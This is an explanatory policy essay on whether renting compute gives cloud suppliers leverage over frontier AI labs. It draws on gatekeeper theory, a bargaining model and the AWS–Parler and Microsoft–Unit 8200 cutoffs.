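# Whether renting compute gave outsiders leverage over frontier AI labs

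## What it would mean for a compute supplier to have leverage over an AI lab

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general AI models. They need compute (chips, data centres and power) to train and run those models. A lab can own its compute or rent it from a compute supplier, which may be a large cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, a smaller specialist, or a rival lab with spare capacity. Some of the leading labs started by renting and have since begun to build their own data centres. Owning or directly controlling the machines is called self-provisioning.

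Some people who work on AI policy worry about labs moving from renting compute to building their own data centres. A lab that rents has a supplier that knows who its customer is, can turn the customer away, and can switch the machines off. A lab that builds its own data centre has no such supplier. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, called the supplier a "natural checkpoint" for future rules on powerful models. They also argued that the United States had an interest in AI developers continuing to rent, because most cloud providers are American and subject to American law.

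The internet went through something similar. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes how regulators relied on the companies that carried or hosted other people's content to remove illegal material and identify wrongdoers. Peer-to-peer file sharing then bypassed those companies and often left no central service for a regulator to blame or shut down.

A checkpoint would be useful because outsiders see little of what happens inside a lab. Outsiders here are the suppliers, governments, rivals, campaigners and members of the public who might influence the lab. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public generally lack basic information about the AI systems that companies run internally, since most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that no outside body oversees whether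 those internal systems have access to the company's own compute and data centres.

But the worry assumes that if the lab had gone on renting, someone else could have seen a dangerous project, refused to serve it or stopped it. Labs did rent for years, so this assumption can be checked against what suppliers did. Checking it requires separating leverage over terms from leverage over conduct, because a supplier could have a great deal of the first without having any of the second. Leverage over terms is the ability to change what a lab pays, signs or buys, and leverage over conduct is the ability to change what it trains, releases or does about safety.

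### Which labs rented, and what they signed

OpenAI and Anthropic are the main renters. OpenAI relied on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, first rented capacity from Oracle, then opened its own data centre in Memphis in 2024. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's data centres, and Meta has mainly supplied itself. The comparison therefore covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in its early period. Google and Meta never had an independent supplier that could refuse them, so building more data centres did not free them from one.

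An ordinary cloud customer rents a few servers by the hour, but a lab training a large model needs thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips in one place, working on the same job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that the main training stage requires months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations. The lab therefore reserves a whole cluster, often before the supplier has finished building it, under a contract that runs for several years. These contracts commonly include a take-or-pay commitment, a promise to pay for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not the lab uses it.

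A frontier lab therefore cannot rent compute anonymously. Its supplier has negotiated with it for months and knows its name, address and credit, even if it might miss other things about the lab.

The contract also contains an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service. The published terms of large cloud providers typically forbid things like illegal activity and attacks on other systems. A suspension clause lets the supplier cut off access if the customer breaks the policy, creates a security risk or stops paying. It is hard to know how much of this standard language remains in a frontier lab's contract, because large customers negotiate their own terms in private and usually ask for notice and time to fix a breach. A supplier that suspends without good grounds also risks a claim for breach of contract. These clauses therefore give the supplier a right to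 act in some circumstances, but they were mostly not written with dangerous AI models in mind.

Leaving is hard for the lab too. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) lists the obstacles: large datasets take a long time to move, suppliers charge fees for moving data out, and each cloud has its own tools and interfaces. Suppliers also offer discounts to customers who commit to a level of spending in advance. Once a customer has signed, these obstacles strengthen the supplier's position in the next price negotiation.

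### The case for suppliers as checkpoints

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that suppliers could do more than collect rent. It compares them to banks and airlines. Governments already require banks to verify customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines to check passengers and deny boarding to some. A compute supplier similarly stands between the state and the AI developer, and there are far fewer suppliers able to host a frontier model than there are banks. The paper gives suppliers four roles.

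- As a securer, the supplier protects the lab's models and data from theft. It guards the building, keeps the hardware's built-in software up to date, separates one customer's work from another's and runs the network defences.
- As a record keeper, it retains information on who used how much compute and when. It needs most of this for billing anyway. Investigators could use the records after an accident to work out which company's system was responsible.
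- As a verifier, it actively checks what the customer reports. Suppose that a rule requires labs to notify the government of any training run above a certain size, and a lab says it trained several small models and no large one. The supplier could compare that account with the lab's actual usage.
- As an enforcer, it restricts the compute of a customer that breaks the rules. It might slow the customer's work, reduce its capacity, shut down one job or close the account altogether. It could do this on a regulator's instruction or under its own terms of service, which the paper suggests suppliers could extend to cover safe AI development.

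The enforcement role makes renting attractive to people who want a way to restrain AI development. Egan and Heim point out that a supplier can end remote access at any time, whereas a government cannot take back a chip once it has allowed its export. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025) argue that because American companies operate many data centres in other countries, the US government could reach compute already installed there, which export controls on new chips cannot do.

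The four roles give suppliers different amounts of power over a lab. Security puts no pressure on the lab, which wants its models protected. Records help mainly after the event. Verification requires both a rule to check against and a supplier that can see enough to check it. What suppliers can observe, and proposals to make them identify and report their customers (know-your-customer, or KYC, rules), are separate subjects. Enforcement can put pressure on a lab, but in 2024 it was imprecise. Heim and colleagues judged that suppliers could readily cut off an account, and often did, but could not act against one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A supplier worried about a single model would have had to threaten to cut off the lab's whole account, which would also have affected paying users who had nothing to do with the problem.

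The paper was also explicitly a proposal. It found no existing US authority that would require a supplier to halt a frontier training run because someone might later misuse the model. Two years later, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes the four roles as "latent capacities", meaning things suppliers could do under suitable rules.

Many leading labs either were part of the company that owned their data centres, like Google's, or had close financial ties to it, like OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. In those cases both sides profit from fast progress, and Heim and colleagues warn that this creates unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and eventually rules to keep suppliers sufficiently independent of their customers, perhaps with the help of antitrust law. This matters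 for the worry about self-provisioning, because few frontier labs had an independent supplier even when they rented.

Heim and colleagues also wanted the duties to apply to compute that a company supplies to itself, so that no lab could avoid them by calling its usage internal. Egan and Heim had raised the same possibility a year earlier. If a legislature adopted that approach, outsiders would lose less leverage than feared when labs supplied their own compute, because the law could require a lab that owns its compute to keep records and report, just as it could a cloud provider. The law could not, however, recreate a separate supplier with the power to refuse the lab.

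*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects compute as a general checkpoint, whoever owns it. It accepts that data-centre rules can serve some domestic purposes but holds that they do not suit broad oversight of frontier AI at home, where limiting compute across the economy would make no sense. It most sharply criticises chips that inspect the computations running on them, which it says would amount to a government-mandated security hole. That criticism does not apply to suppliers that only keep billing records, though it comes closer to applying to those that examine what a model is doing.

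### When a private gatekeeper works

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman studied the general problem long before anyone rented out AI chips. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold someone liable for another person's misconduct because he could have disrupted it by withholding his cooperation. His examples were lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. A crooked company usually needs an auditor's signature, and an auditor who refuses to sign can stop the fraud. Kraakman set out four conditions, which Zittrain later applied to the internet:

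1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Private parties lack sufficient incentives to act as gatekeepers of their own accord.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers him.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

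He also counted the cost to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper that polices everyone creates friction with customers who have done nothing wrong.

Frontier labs don't fit the first condition well. Zittrain explains that regulators turned to internet intermediaries because individual users were hard to find and had no money to pay damages. A frontier lab is easy to find and has plenty of money, so a government can punish it directly and needs a supplier mainly for information it cannot get from the lab's own reports. Heim and colleagues argue that self-reporting may become less reliable as the incentives to conceal grow.

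On the second condition, a supplier's revenue rises with the lab's usage, which weakens its incentive to police the lab. Spier and Van Loo (2025) similarly argue that online platforms can have financial incentives to allow bad actors, and that economics gives no good reason to shield platforms broadly from liability. Kraakman, who was asking when to compel gatekeepers to act, treats this weak incentive as a reason to impose a legal duty. It is also a reason to doubt that suppliers would act as checkpoints without one, yet the worry about labs providing their own compute often assumes that suppliers were vigilant without being compelled.

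The third condition depends on the market. Ramzanali reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds of the cloud market, which suggests that a lab has few alternatives. Heim and colleagues calculate that a lab would need more than ten suppliers to keep a next-generation training run below a reporting threshold by splitting it up. Replacing a lost supplier is easier, because the lab needs only one willing company with enough chips, and a rival supplier may be eager to win a famous customer.

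The fourth condition, detection at reasonable cost, depends on what the gatekeeper has to detect. Kraakman distinguished between whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing, bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and influence complicated behaviour. Auditors can be chaperones because their job requires them to read the client's books. A compute supplier also has a long relationship with its client, but it has no comparable reason to read the client's code, and its customers pay it partly not to look. It is therefore better suited to being a bouncer, but overseeing the decisions that worry people about frontier AI, such as whether a lab tests a model properly before releasing it, requires a chaperone.

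Badly designed liability can even discourage a company from monitoring its customers. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases from the early days of online services. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe as a passive distributor and cleared it of responsibility for a newsletter on its service. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because Prodigy had tried to screen its users' posts. The second court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to be more passive. Congress later overrode the 1995 decision by statute, but a compute supplier's lawyers could still conclude that inspecting a lab's work would increase the supplier's liability.

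When governments make companies into enforcers, those companies' contracts reflect that role. The law article *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that must reserve a right to inspect the businesses they deal with, and must pressure or punish those they find breaking the rules. A similar inspection right in a lab's compute contract would be good evidence that the supplier works as a checkpoint, and much stronger evidence than a general ban on illegal use.

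### Bargaining power and fallbacks

A supplier may have the legal right to refuse a lab but lack the bargaining power to exercise that right. Bargaining power depends on each side's fallback, which is what that side would have if the deal ended. In a simple economic model, two parties create joint value by working together, and each must receive at least its fallback or it would leave. The surplus is the value that remains after subtracting both fallbacks, and the model assumes that the parties split it equally.

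Suppose a deal between a lab and a supplier is worth 100 a month to them jointly, after running costs. The rent determines how they share it. In a chip shortage, the lab could find only a little capacity elsewhere, late and at a high price, so its fallback is worth 40. The supplier could rent the cluster to someone else, but only after a delay and for less, so its fallback is worth 30. The deal is therefore worth 30 more than the two fallbacks combined, and each side gets its own fallback plus 15.

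In a glut, other suppliers have idle machines and compete for the lab's business, which raises the lab's fallback to 70. Without the lab, the supplier's cluster would be nearly empty, so the supplier's fallback drops to 5. The surplus is now 25, and each side gets 12.5 on top of its fallback.

| Hypothetical monthly values | Shortage | Glut |
|---|---:|---:|
| Joint value of the deal | 100 | 100 |
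| Lab's fallback | 40 | 70 |
| Supplier's fallback | 30 | 5 |
| Surplus to split | 30 | 25 |
| Lab receives | 55 | 82.5 |
| Supplier receives | 45 | 17.5 |

The lab's share equals half of the joint value plus half of the difference between the two fallbacks, so a party gains by improving its fallback even if it never uses it. Suppose the lab in the shortage builds a modest data centre of its own, which raises its fallback from 40 to 60. It now receives 65 instead of 55 from its deal with the supplier, even though it still rents. Labs therefore have reason to build their own capacity, because doing so reduces a supplier's leverage over terms. In Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?*, an analyst attributes Anthropic's and OpenAI's building plans to shortages, rationing and a wish not to leave their destiny to the big cloud companies. He also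 expects the labs to save money in the long run.

The model leaves out that one party may get more than half the surplus because it is more patient or better informed, and that neither party knows the other's fallback exactly. It fits best when the parties are signing, renewing or enlarging a contract, because partway through a take-or-pay contract, a lab that leaves still owes the minimum payments and a supplier that leaves may owe damages. A real supplier's potential loss depends on the size of its contracts with particular labs, which varies widely among suppliers.

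### From terms to conduct

Unlike a rent increase, a demand about safety usually doesn't earn the supplier money, so leverage over a lab's conduct requires more than good alternatives to renting to that lab.

In the shortage example, the supplier might ask the lab to hold back each new model until outside testers have examined it. The delay costs the lab 10 a month and earns the supplier nothing. The deal is now worth 90, the surplus shrinks from 30 to 20, and an equal split gives the lab 50 and the supplier 40. Each gets 5 less than before, so the supplier bears half the cost of a precaution whose benefits go to other people. It could try to keep the rent unchanged and make the lab bear the full 10, but a threat strong enough to do that could have raised the rent by 10 instead, so the supplier would be giving up that extra rent to get the testing.

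In the glut, the same demand cuts the supplier's income from the deal by more than a quarter, from 17.5 to 12.5. If the lab refuses outright and the supplier keeps its word, the supplier falls back to 5 and the lab to 70, and the lab's new supplier may not ask about testing.

The supplier must therefore also be willing to lose money over something it does not profit from. A law could make it liable for serving a reckless customer, so that the lab's conduct could cost the supplier money; Kraakman's scheme relies on this. Its staff, its other customers or the press could embarrass it for working with the lab. Its managers might think the lab's behaviour wrong and accept the loss. In each case, the supplier's reason for making demands comes from outside the rental contract, and the outsider who provided that reason might have been able to press the lab directly.

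A supplier can also have less worthy reasons for making demands of a lab. Ramzanali points out that the parent companies of the big clouds supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the firms that rent from them. A supplier that competes with a lab may welcome a delay to the lab's next model, and can present its demand as a safety measure. A supplier that owns shares in the lab has the opposite bias, because a delay can lower the value of its stake on top of any other losses.

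A supplier would clearly show leverage over a lab's conduct if it gave up revenue, or credibly threatened to, because of something the lab was training, releasing or neglecting, and the lab changed course as a result. If the lab moved to another supplier and carried on as before, the first supplier's refusal to sell it compute would only have cost both sides money.

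## Parler and Amazon Web Services, 2021

In January 2021 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped serving the social network Parler because of its users' posts. Parler did not develop AI, but its case is an example of a large supplier refusing a paying customer over the customer's conduct. Parler sued, so both companies had to tell the court what they had done and when.

### From the first complaint to the shutdown

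Parler launched in 2018 as a conservative alternative to Twitter and removed as few posts as it could. Posts appeared without screening, and when users reported one, a jury of trained members voted on whether to take it down. Parler accepted AWS's customer agreement, including its acceptable use policy, in June 2018.

In mid-November 2020, AWS received reports that Parler was hosting threats of violence. On 17 November it sent Parler two examples and asked how the company dealt with such posts. In its court filing, AWS said it reported more than 100 further posts over the next seven weeks, including calls to assassinate politicians and shoot police officers (Amazon Web Services, 2021). AWS complained that Parler removed them late or only after reminders.

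Parler's policy chief gave a different account. In *Declaration of Amy Peikoff*, Peikoff (2021) swore that AWS flagged no specific posts between 19 December and 8 January, and that before 8 January it never called Parler's moderation a breach of contract. AWS was also trying to sell Parler more services. In *Declaration of John Matze, Jr. in Support of Parler's Motion*, Matze (2021), Parler's chief executive, says that in September AWS offered to finance the company through a startup programme. In November the two sides discussed moving Parler to Amazon's own database software, which would have made it harder for Parler to leave AWS.

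On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, seeking to overturn his election defeat. AWS forwarded a general complaint about Parler that day, and Peikoff replied with a list of measures. She says AWS told her on 7 January that the complaint had been for information only and that she should consider the matter "resolved".

Twitter banned Trump on 8 January, and so many new users joined Parler that its service failed for about seven hours. A backlog of about 26,000 reported posts built up. Computer Weekly reported that Apple and Google had removed Parler from their app stores by Saturday 9 January. That evening, AWS gave notice that it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday.

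Parler's *Verified Complaint* (2021) explains why losing AWS was worse than losing the app stores. After Apple and Google dropped the app, people who already had it could keep using it, but without a host neither the app nor the website worked for anyone.

Parler had less than thirty hours before the cutoff. On Sunday Peikoff told AWS that Parler was about to deploy software that would hide posts likely to incite violence until the jury had cleared them, and asked it to reconsider. Matze suggested buying Amazon's own image-recognition software. He says the AWS team made clear on a last call that night that it was ending the relationship for good. AWS cut off Parler's service on the night of 10 to 11 January.

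### Suspension or termination

Parler sued on 11 January and asked the court to make AWS restore its service while the case continued. Parler relied on a clause that lets either side end the agreement over a material breach only if the breach is not fixed within 30 days of notice. AWS answered that it had suspended the account, not terminated it, and that the agreement let it suspend immediately.

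In its reply brief, Parler (2021) argued that the suspension was in fact a termination. AWS had offered to preserve Parler's data so that Parler could move it to other servers, which would make little sense if the suspension were temporary.

The court didn't have to decide whether AWS had suspended or terminated Parler's account. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) cites the clause immediately after the one Parler cited. That clause lets AWS terminate immediately, with no time to fix the problem, whenever it has the right to suspend, which includes when the customer is in breach. Parler did not deny that some posts on its network violated the acceptable use policy, so AWS could suspend or terminate the account by giving notice.

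To win a preliminary injunction, Parler had to show that it would probably win the case, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of fairness between the parties favoured it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the injunction on 21 January, for these reasons:

- Parler was unlikely to win on the contract, because of the clause above.
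- Its antitrust claim, that AWS had dropped it to protect Twitter, had almost no evidence behind it. Nothing showed that the two companies had acted together, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's feed, so it had no equivalent service to withdraw.
- Its claim that AWS had wrongfully interfered with its business failed for similar reasons, since AWS appeared to be using a right the contract gave it.
- The judge made no finding on whether Parler would go out of business, but noted its admission that money could compensate for much of the harm.
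- The public interest did not favour forcing AWS to host violent content, particularly so soon after the attack on the Capitol.

The ruling left Parler's underlying claims open. Parler later dropped the suit and, according to Data Center Dynamics, immediately filed another with wider claims.

A supplier with these terms can act very quickly, though a frontier lab would probably have negotiated to remove them. The court also had an easy question to decide, because Parler did not contest the violations. If AWS accused a lab of testing a model too little before release, the lab could reply that the acceptable use policy did not mention testing, and the judge would have to decide whether the lab had breached its contract.

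### Five weeks offline

Before the shutdown, Matze told users that Parler would be back within 12 hours because it had never relied on Amazon's proprietary systems. Two days later, Parler told the court in its complaint that its app and website were written to work with AWS's technology and that moving would mean rewriting code.

Parler had begun to prepare a fallback. A summary of a call between the two companies on 15 December, attached to Peikoff's declaration, mentions a backup cluster that Parler was building elsewhere. According to the summary, Parler might eventually run its everyday load on private machines and keep AWS for busy periods because of the amount of "abuse", apparently meaning abuse reports. AWS's complaints had therefore given Parler a reason to provide more of its own computing well before AWS threatened to cut it off.

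The backup did not keep Parler online. Matze lists other companies that dropped Parler after AWS did, including its suppliers of database support, staff messaging and card payments. NPR's *Why SkySilk Came Out of Nowhere To Save Parler After Capitol Riot* reports that six other web hosts turned Parler down. A software engineer's blog post, *Looking at Parler specs and their architecture*, estimated that buying equivalent hardware would cost $7.5 million or more and that the parts alone would take months to order.

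Parler came back on 15 February, five weeks after the cutoff, on servers from SkySilk, a little-known hosting company in Los Angeles. The site was only partly working, with private messaging switched off, according to a newspaper report relayed in Slashdot's *Parler is Back Online*. Sverdlik (2021) reported in *Rebekah Mercer “Wrote Checks” for Data Centers to Relaunch Parler* that Mercer, an early backer from a wealthy family of conservative donors, paid for the data centres.

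A frontier lab would be too big for a host like SkySilk, and larger suppliers might have no spare capacity during a shortage. But a lab is a much more attractive customer than Parler was in January 2021, when hosting it meant bad publicity and attacks by hackers. Parler's five weeks offline are therefore a poor basis for estimating how long a lab would be offline.

### What the outage did to Parler's users

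AWS said it acted to prevent further access to violent content. Cutting off Parler would do less to achieve that if its users read similar material elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether they did in a peer-reviewed study, *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (2023).

The researchers used two panels run by the research company Nielsen, which pays people to let it track their internet use. The panels covered 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users in the United States. Besides Parler, they counted ten sites and apps with loose moderation as fringe platforms, including Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan.

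Overall use of fringe platforms rose while Parler was offline, but the Capitol attack may have caused this by drawing new people to them. To isolate the effect of the outage, the researchers compared people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 (135 on desktop and 209 on mobile) with people who had spent less than three minutes on Parler but more than three on other fringe platforms (265 on desktop and 387 on mobile). They matched the groups on demographic characteristics and earlier activity.

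They then applied a method called difference-in-differences. For each group, they calculated how the chance of visiting a platform on a given day changed between December and the period from 11 January to 25 February. Subtracting the second group's change from the first group's gives the estimated effect of the outage, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their activity moved in parallel before the cutoff, which makes this assumption more believable.

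| Effect on the chance of a visit on a given day, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parler | −7.4 (−10.4 to −4.4) | −17.6 (−21.7 to −13.5) |
| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 (5.8 to 15.9) | +15.9 (10.2 to 21.7) |
| All fringe platforms, including Parler | Small, not statistically significant | Small, not statistically significant |

The outage kept people off Parler, and they went to its competitors instead. The study measures visits, so it does not show whether people saw less incitement on the other sites or whether the shutdown disrupted plans for violence in the days before the presidential inauguration. It also covers an unusual few weeks in American politics. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues date Parler's relaunch to 25 February, ten days after the press reported its return, so the last part of their outage period may include some use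 of the restored site.

Something similar could happen if a supplier cut off one AI lab, since many of the lab's paying users could switch to another lab's model within a day. Their switch would matter if the supplier objected to a product that several labs offered. It would matter less if the danger came from one training run, because halting that run would achieve the supplier's aim wherever the users went.

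### How good a precedent is it?

Parler changed its conduct somewhat. Fortune (2021) reported on recordings of internal calls in which Parler's managers described the new moderation system. Software would remove posts that incited violence, while posts attacking people for their race or sexual orientation would stay up behind a filter. Peikoff had already told the court that dealing with AWS had made Parler more proactive, and that Parler had been working on automated screening since December.

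AWS does not deserve sole credit for any later reform at Parler, because Apple and Google had also dropped the company over the same problem. On 10 January, Parler offered to hold back suspect posts, a concession AWS might have bargained for, but AWS turned it down. AWS used its power to stop hosting Parler and left any reform to Parler and its next host.

AWS could also detect violations easily. Parler's posts were public and people complained about them, so AWS could forward examples without inspecting anything on its own servers. The public can't see a lab's training runs or unreleased models, so it can't complain about them.

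Refusing to host Parler cost Amazon very little. Parler's bill is not public, but even if the company had paid AWS ten times the engineer's $7.5 million hardware estimate every year, that would have been less than 0.2 per cent of AWS's 2020 revenue of about $45 billion. By contrast, OpenAI's November 2025 contract with AWS was worth $38 billion over seven years. That averages $5.4 billion a year, or about 5 per cent of AWS's 2024 revenue. If Amazon refused to serve Anthropic, it would also damage a company in which it owns a stake.

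The timing weakens the precedent further. AWS had known about the threats since November 2020 and complained to Parler for seven weeks, but it gave notice only after the deadly attack on the Capitol and Twitter's ban on Trump. A group of Amazon employees publicly demanded the cutoff the day AWS gave notice, and Parler blamed their pressure in its reply brief. AWS had a better reason to act because violent posts were multiplying and Parler planned to rely on volunteers to remove them. The outcry and the surge in violent posts came in the same few days, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the decision.

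Amazon had dropped a controversial customer under pressure once before. WikiLeaks began releasing leaked American diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010 and moved its site to Amazon's servers while hackers were attacking it. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon about the hosting, and Amazon stopped hosting the site on 1 December. Amazon denied that the government's inquiry was the reason. It said WikiLeaks did not own the rights to the documents and could not have edited them carefully enough to avoid endangering people.

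WikiLeaks was back online with a Swedish host within hours after Amazon cut it off, and volunteers soon put up hundreds of copies of the site. Amazon moved faster than it did with Parler, but the cutoff hardly interrupted WikiLeaks' work. In both cases, Amazon gave up a tiny customer during a national scandal.

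## Microsoft and the Israeli military unit, 2025

In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts communications and is roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. Unit 8200's files were private, unlike Parler's offending posts, so Microsoft had to decide without looking at the files whether the unit had broken the company's rules. A supplier worried about a lab's training run would face much the same problem.

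### From the protests to the cutoff

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of Microsoft workers named after the company's cloud platform, Azure, had been campaigning for months against Microsoft's business with Israel during the war in Gaza. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* describes sit-ins, encampments and office disruptions. In April 2025 an employee interrupted the head of Microsoft's AI business at the company's 50th anniversary celebration, and Microsoft later fired that employee and another protester.

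On 15 May Microsoft published the result of a first review. The Associated Press reported that the company acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service.

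On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation. They had interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the commander of Unit 8200 met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit had previously stored recordings of the phone calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. Azure gave it room for the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources said that officers used the recordings to plan air strikes and find grounds for arrests.

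Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it. Microsoft said the new allegations were more precise than earlier ones and that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. Later that month, protesters got into the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president.

Smith announced the cutoff to employees on 25 September, seven weeks after the Guardian published its investigation. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within the defence ministry. Microsoft had not finished its review but had already found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account.

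### What Microsoft could see

Smith said the review followed two principles: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not open its customers' content in this type of investigation. The investigators therefore worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services.

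Records of that kind can't show that the stored files are phone calls, or whose calls they are. Many customers store huge amounts of data and pay for AI tools to process it. The journalists' sources supplied the missing information, and Smith thanked the Guardian for drawing on people outside Microsoft who had information the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft had held the records for years without acting on them, but once it had a specific allegation, it could use them to corroborate some of it.

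Smith was describing a promise to customers, and a company could write that promise differently. A customer can also add a technical barrier by encrypting its files and keeping the keys.

Customer privacy also explains only part of what Microsoft missed, because Microsoft had some of the evidence itself. According to the leaked documents, Unit 8200 planned to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material, and Microsoft engineers were in daily contact with the unit. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but knew that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. The May review stated that it did not cover software on customers' own machines or government clouds run by other companies. Neither gap explains the failure, since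 the recordings were reportedly on Azure.

Microsoft denies that its leaders knew. It told the Guardian it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. It also said its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting.

The first review had depended heavily on what employees chose to disclose. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, concludes in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at Microsoft came to doubt whether some staff in Israel had been open with headquarters. The second inquiry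 examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the army after the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023. Several of those managing projects with Unit 8200 were its veterans or reservists.

The account was also valuable to the people who managed it. In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Headquarters could afford to lose this business much more easily than the subsidiary could, because even a billion dollars over five years would have averaged less than 0.1 per cent of Microsoft's annual revenue, which was about $282 billion in the year to June 2025.

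### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. Smith said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region would continue. The defence ministry kept buying software and professional, cloud and AI services, such as translation. It also has a contract for software licences worth about $125 million, signed in 2024 and running to 2027. Middle East Eye found the contract in an Israeli budget report, according to Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*.

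This cutoff was more selective than Parler's. Microsoft avoided the all-or-nothing choice that Heim and colleagues had described, because a large customer's account consists of many subscriptions and the supplier can disable some of them. A selective cutoff would help against a lab only if the worrying project had its own subscription or cluster. A large training run usually has its own reserved cluster, but a small experiment might share machines with the lab's other work.

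Microsoft also gave ministry representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with its terms, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. A supplier that won't read its customer's files can still ask the customer to account for them.

Unit 8200 had probably removed its recordings before Microsoft acted. They amounted to as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), and the unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August investigation. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS, in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the newspaper's request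 for comment, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the data reached AWS. In its final summary, Microsoft says only that the ministry "apparently" planned a move to a competitor, and it relies on public reporting for that claim.

Reports differ on how much the decision damaged Unit 8200. An Israeli official told CNN that it had not impaired the military's operational capabilities, according to Straight Arrow News' *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech*. The Israeli business newspaper Globes warned in *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* that losing the ability to store the calls could harm national security, because the army listens to them for talk of planned attacks. The official had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but if the unit had already moved its archive, the official's claim is more plausible. The military had said in August that Microsoft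 was not working with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Smith's reviewers found in the company's accounts.

Unit 8200 had reasonable fallbacks too. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been much cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft, although others said the archive was too big for military servers alone.

Human rights groups welcomed the decision and asked for further action. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called it an "important first step". The day after the announcement, Human Rights Watch and five partner groups had written to Microsoft, urging it to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and end any that contributed to abuses. Amnesty International (2025) made a similar request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, also sent letters to Google and Amazon.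 According to EFF, neither gave a substantive answer.

### What happened by late 2026

Alon Haimovich left his post as head of Microsoft's Israeli business in 2026, after the company investigated its dealings with the defence ministry. Leaked documents suggested that he had helped expand the relationship with Unit 8200 after the 2021 meeting, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance division reportedly left as well.

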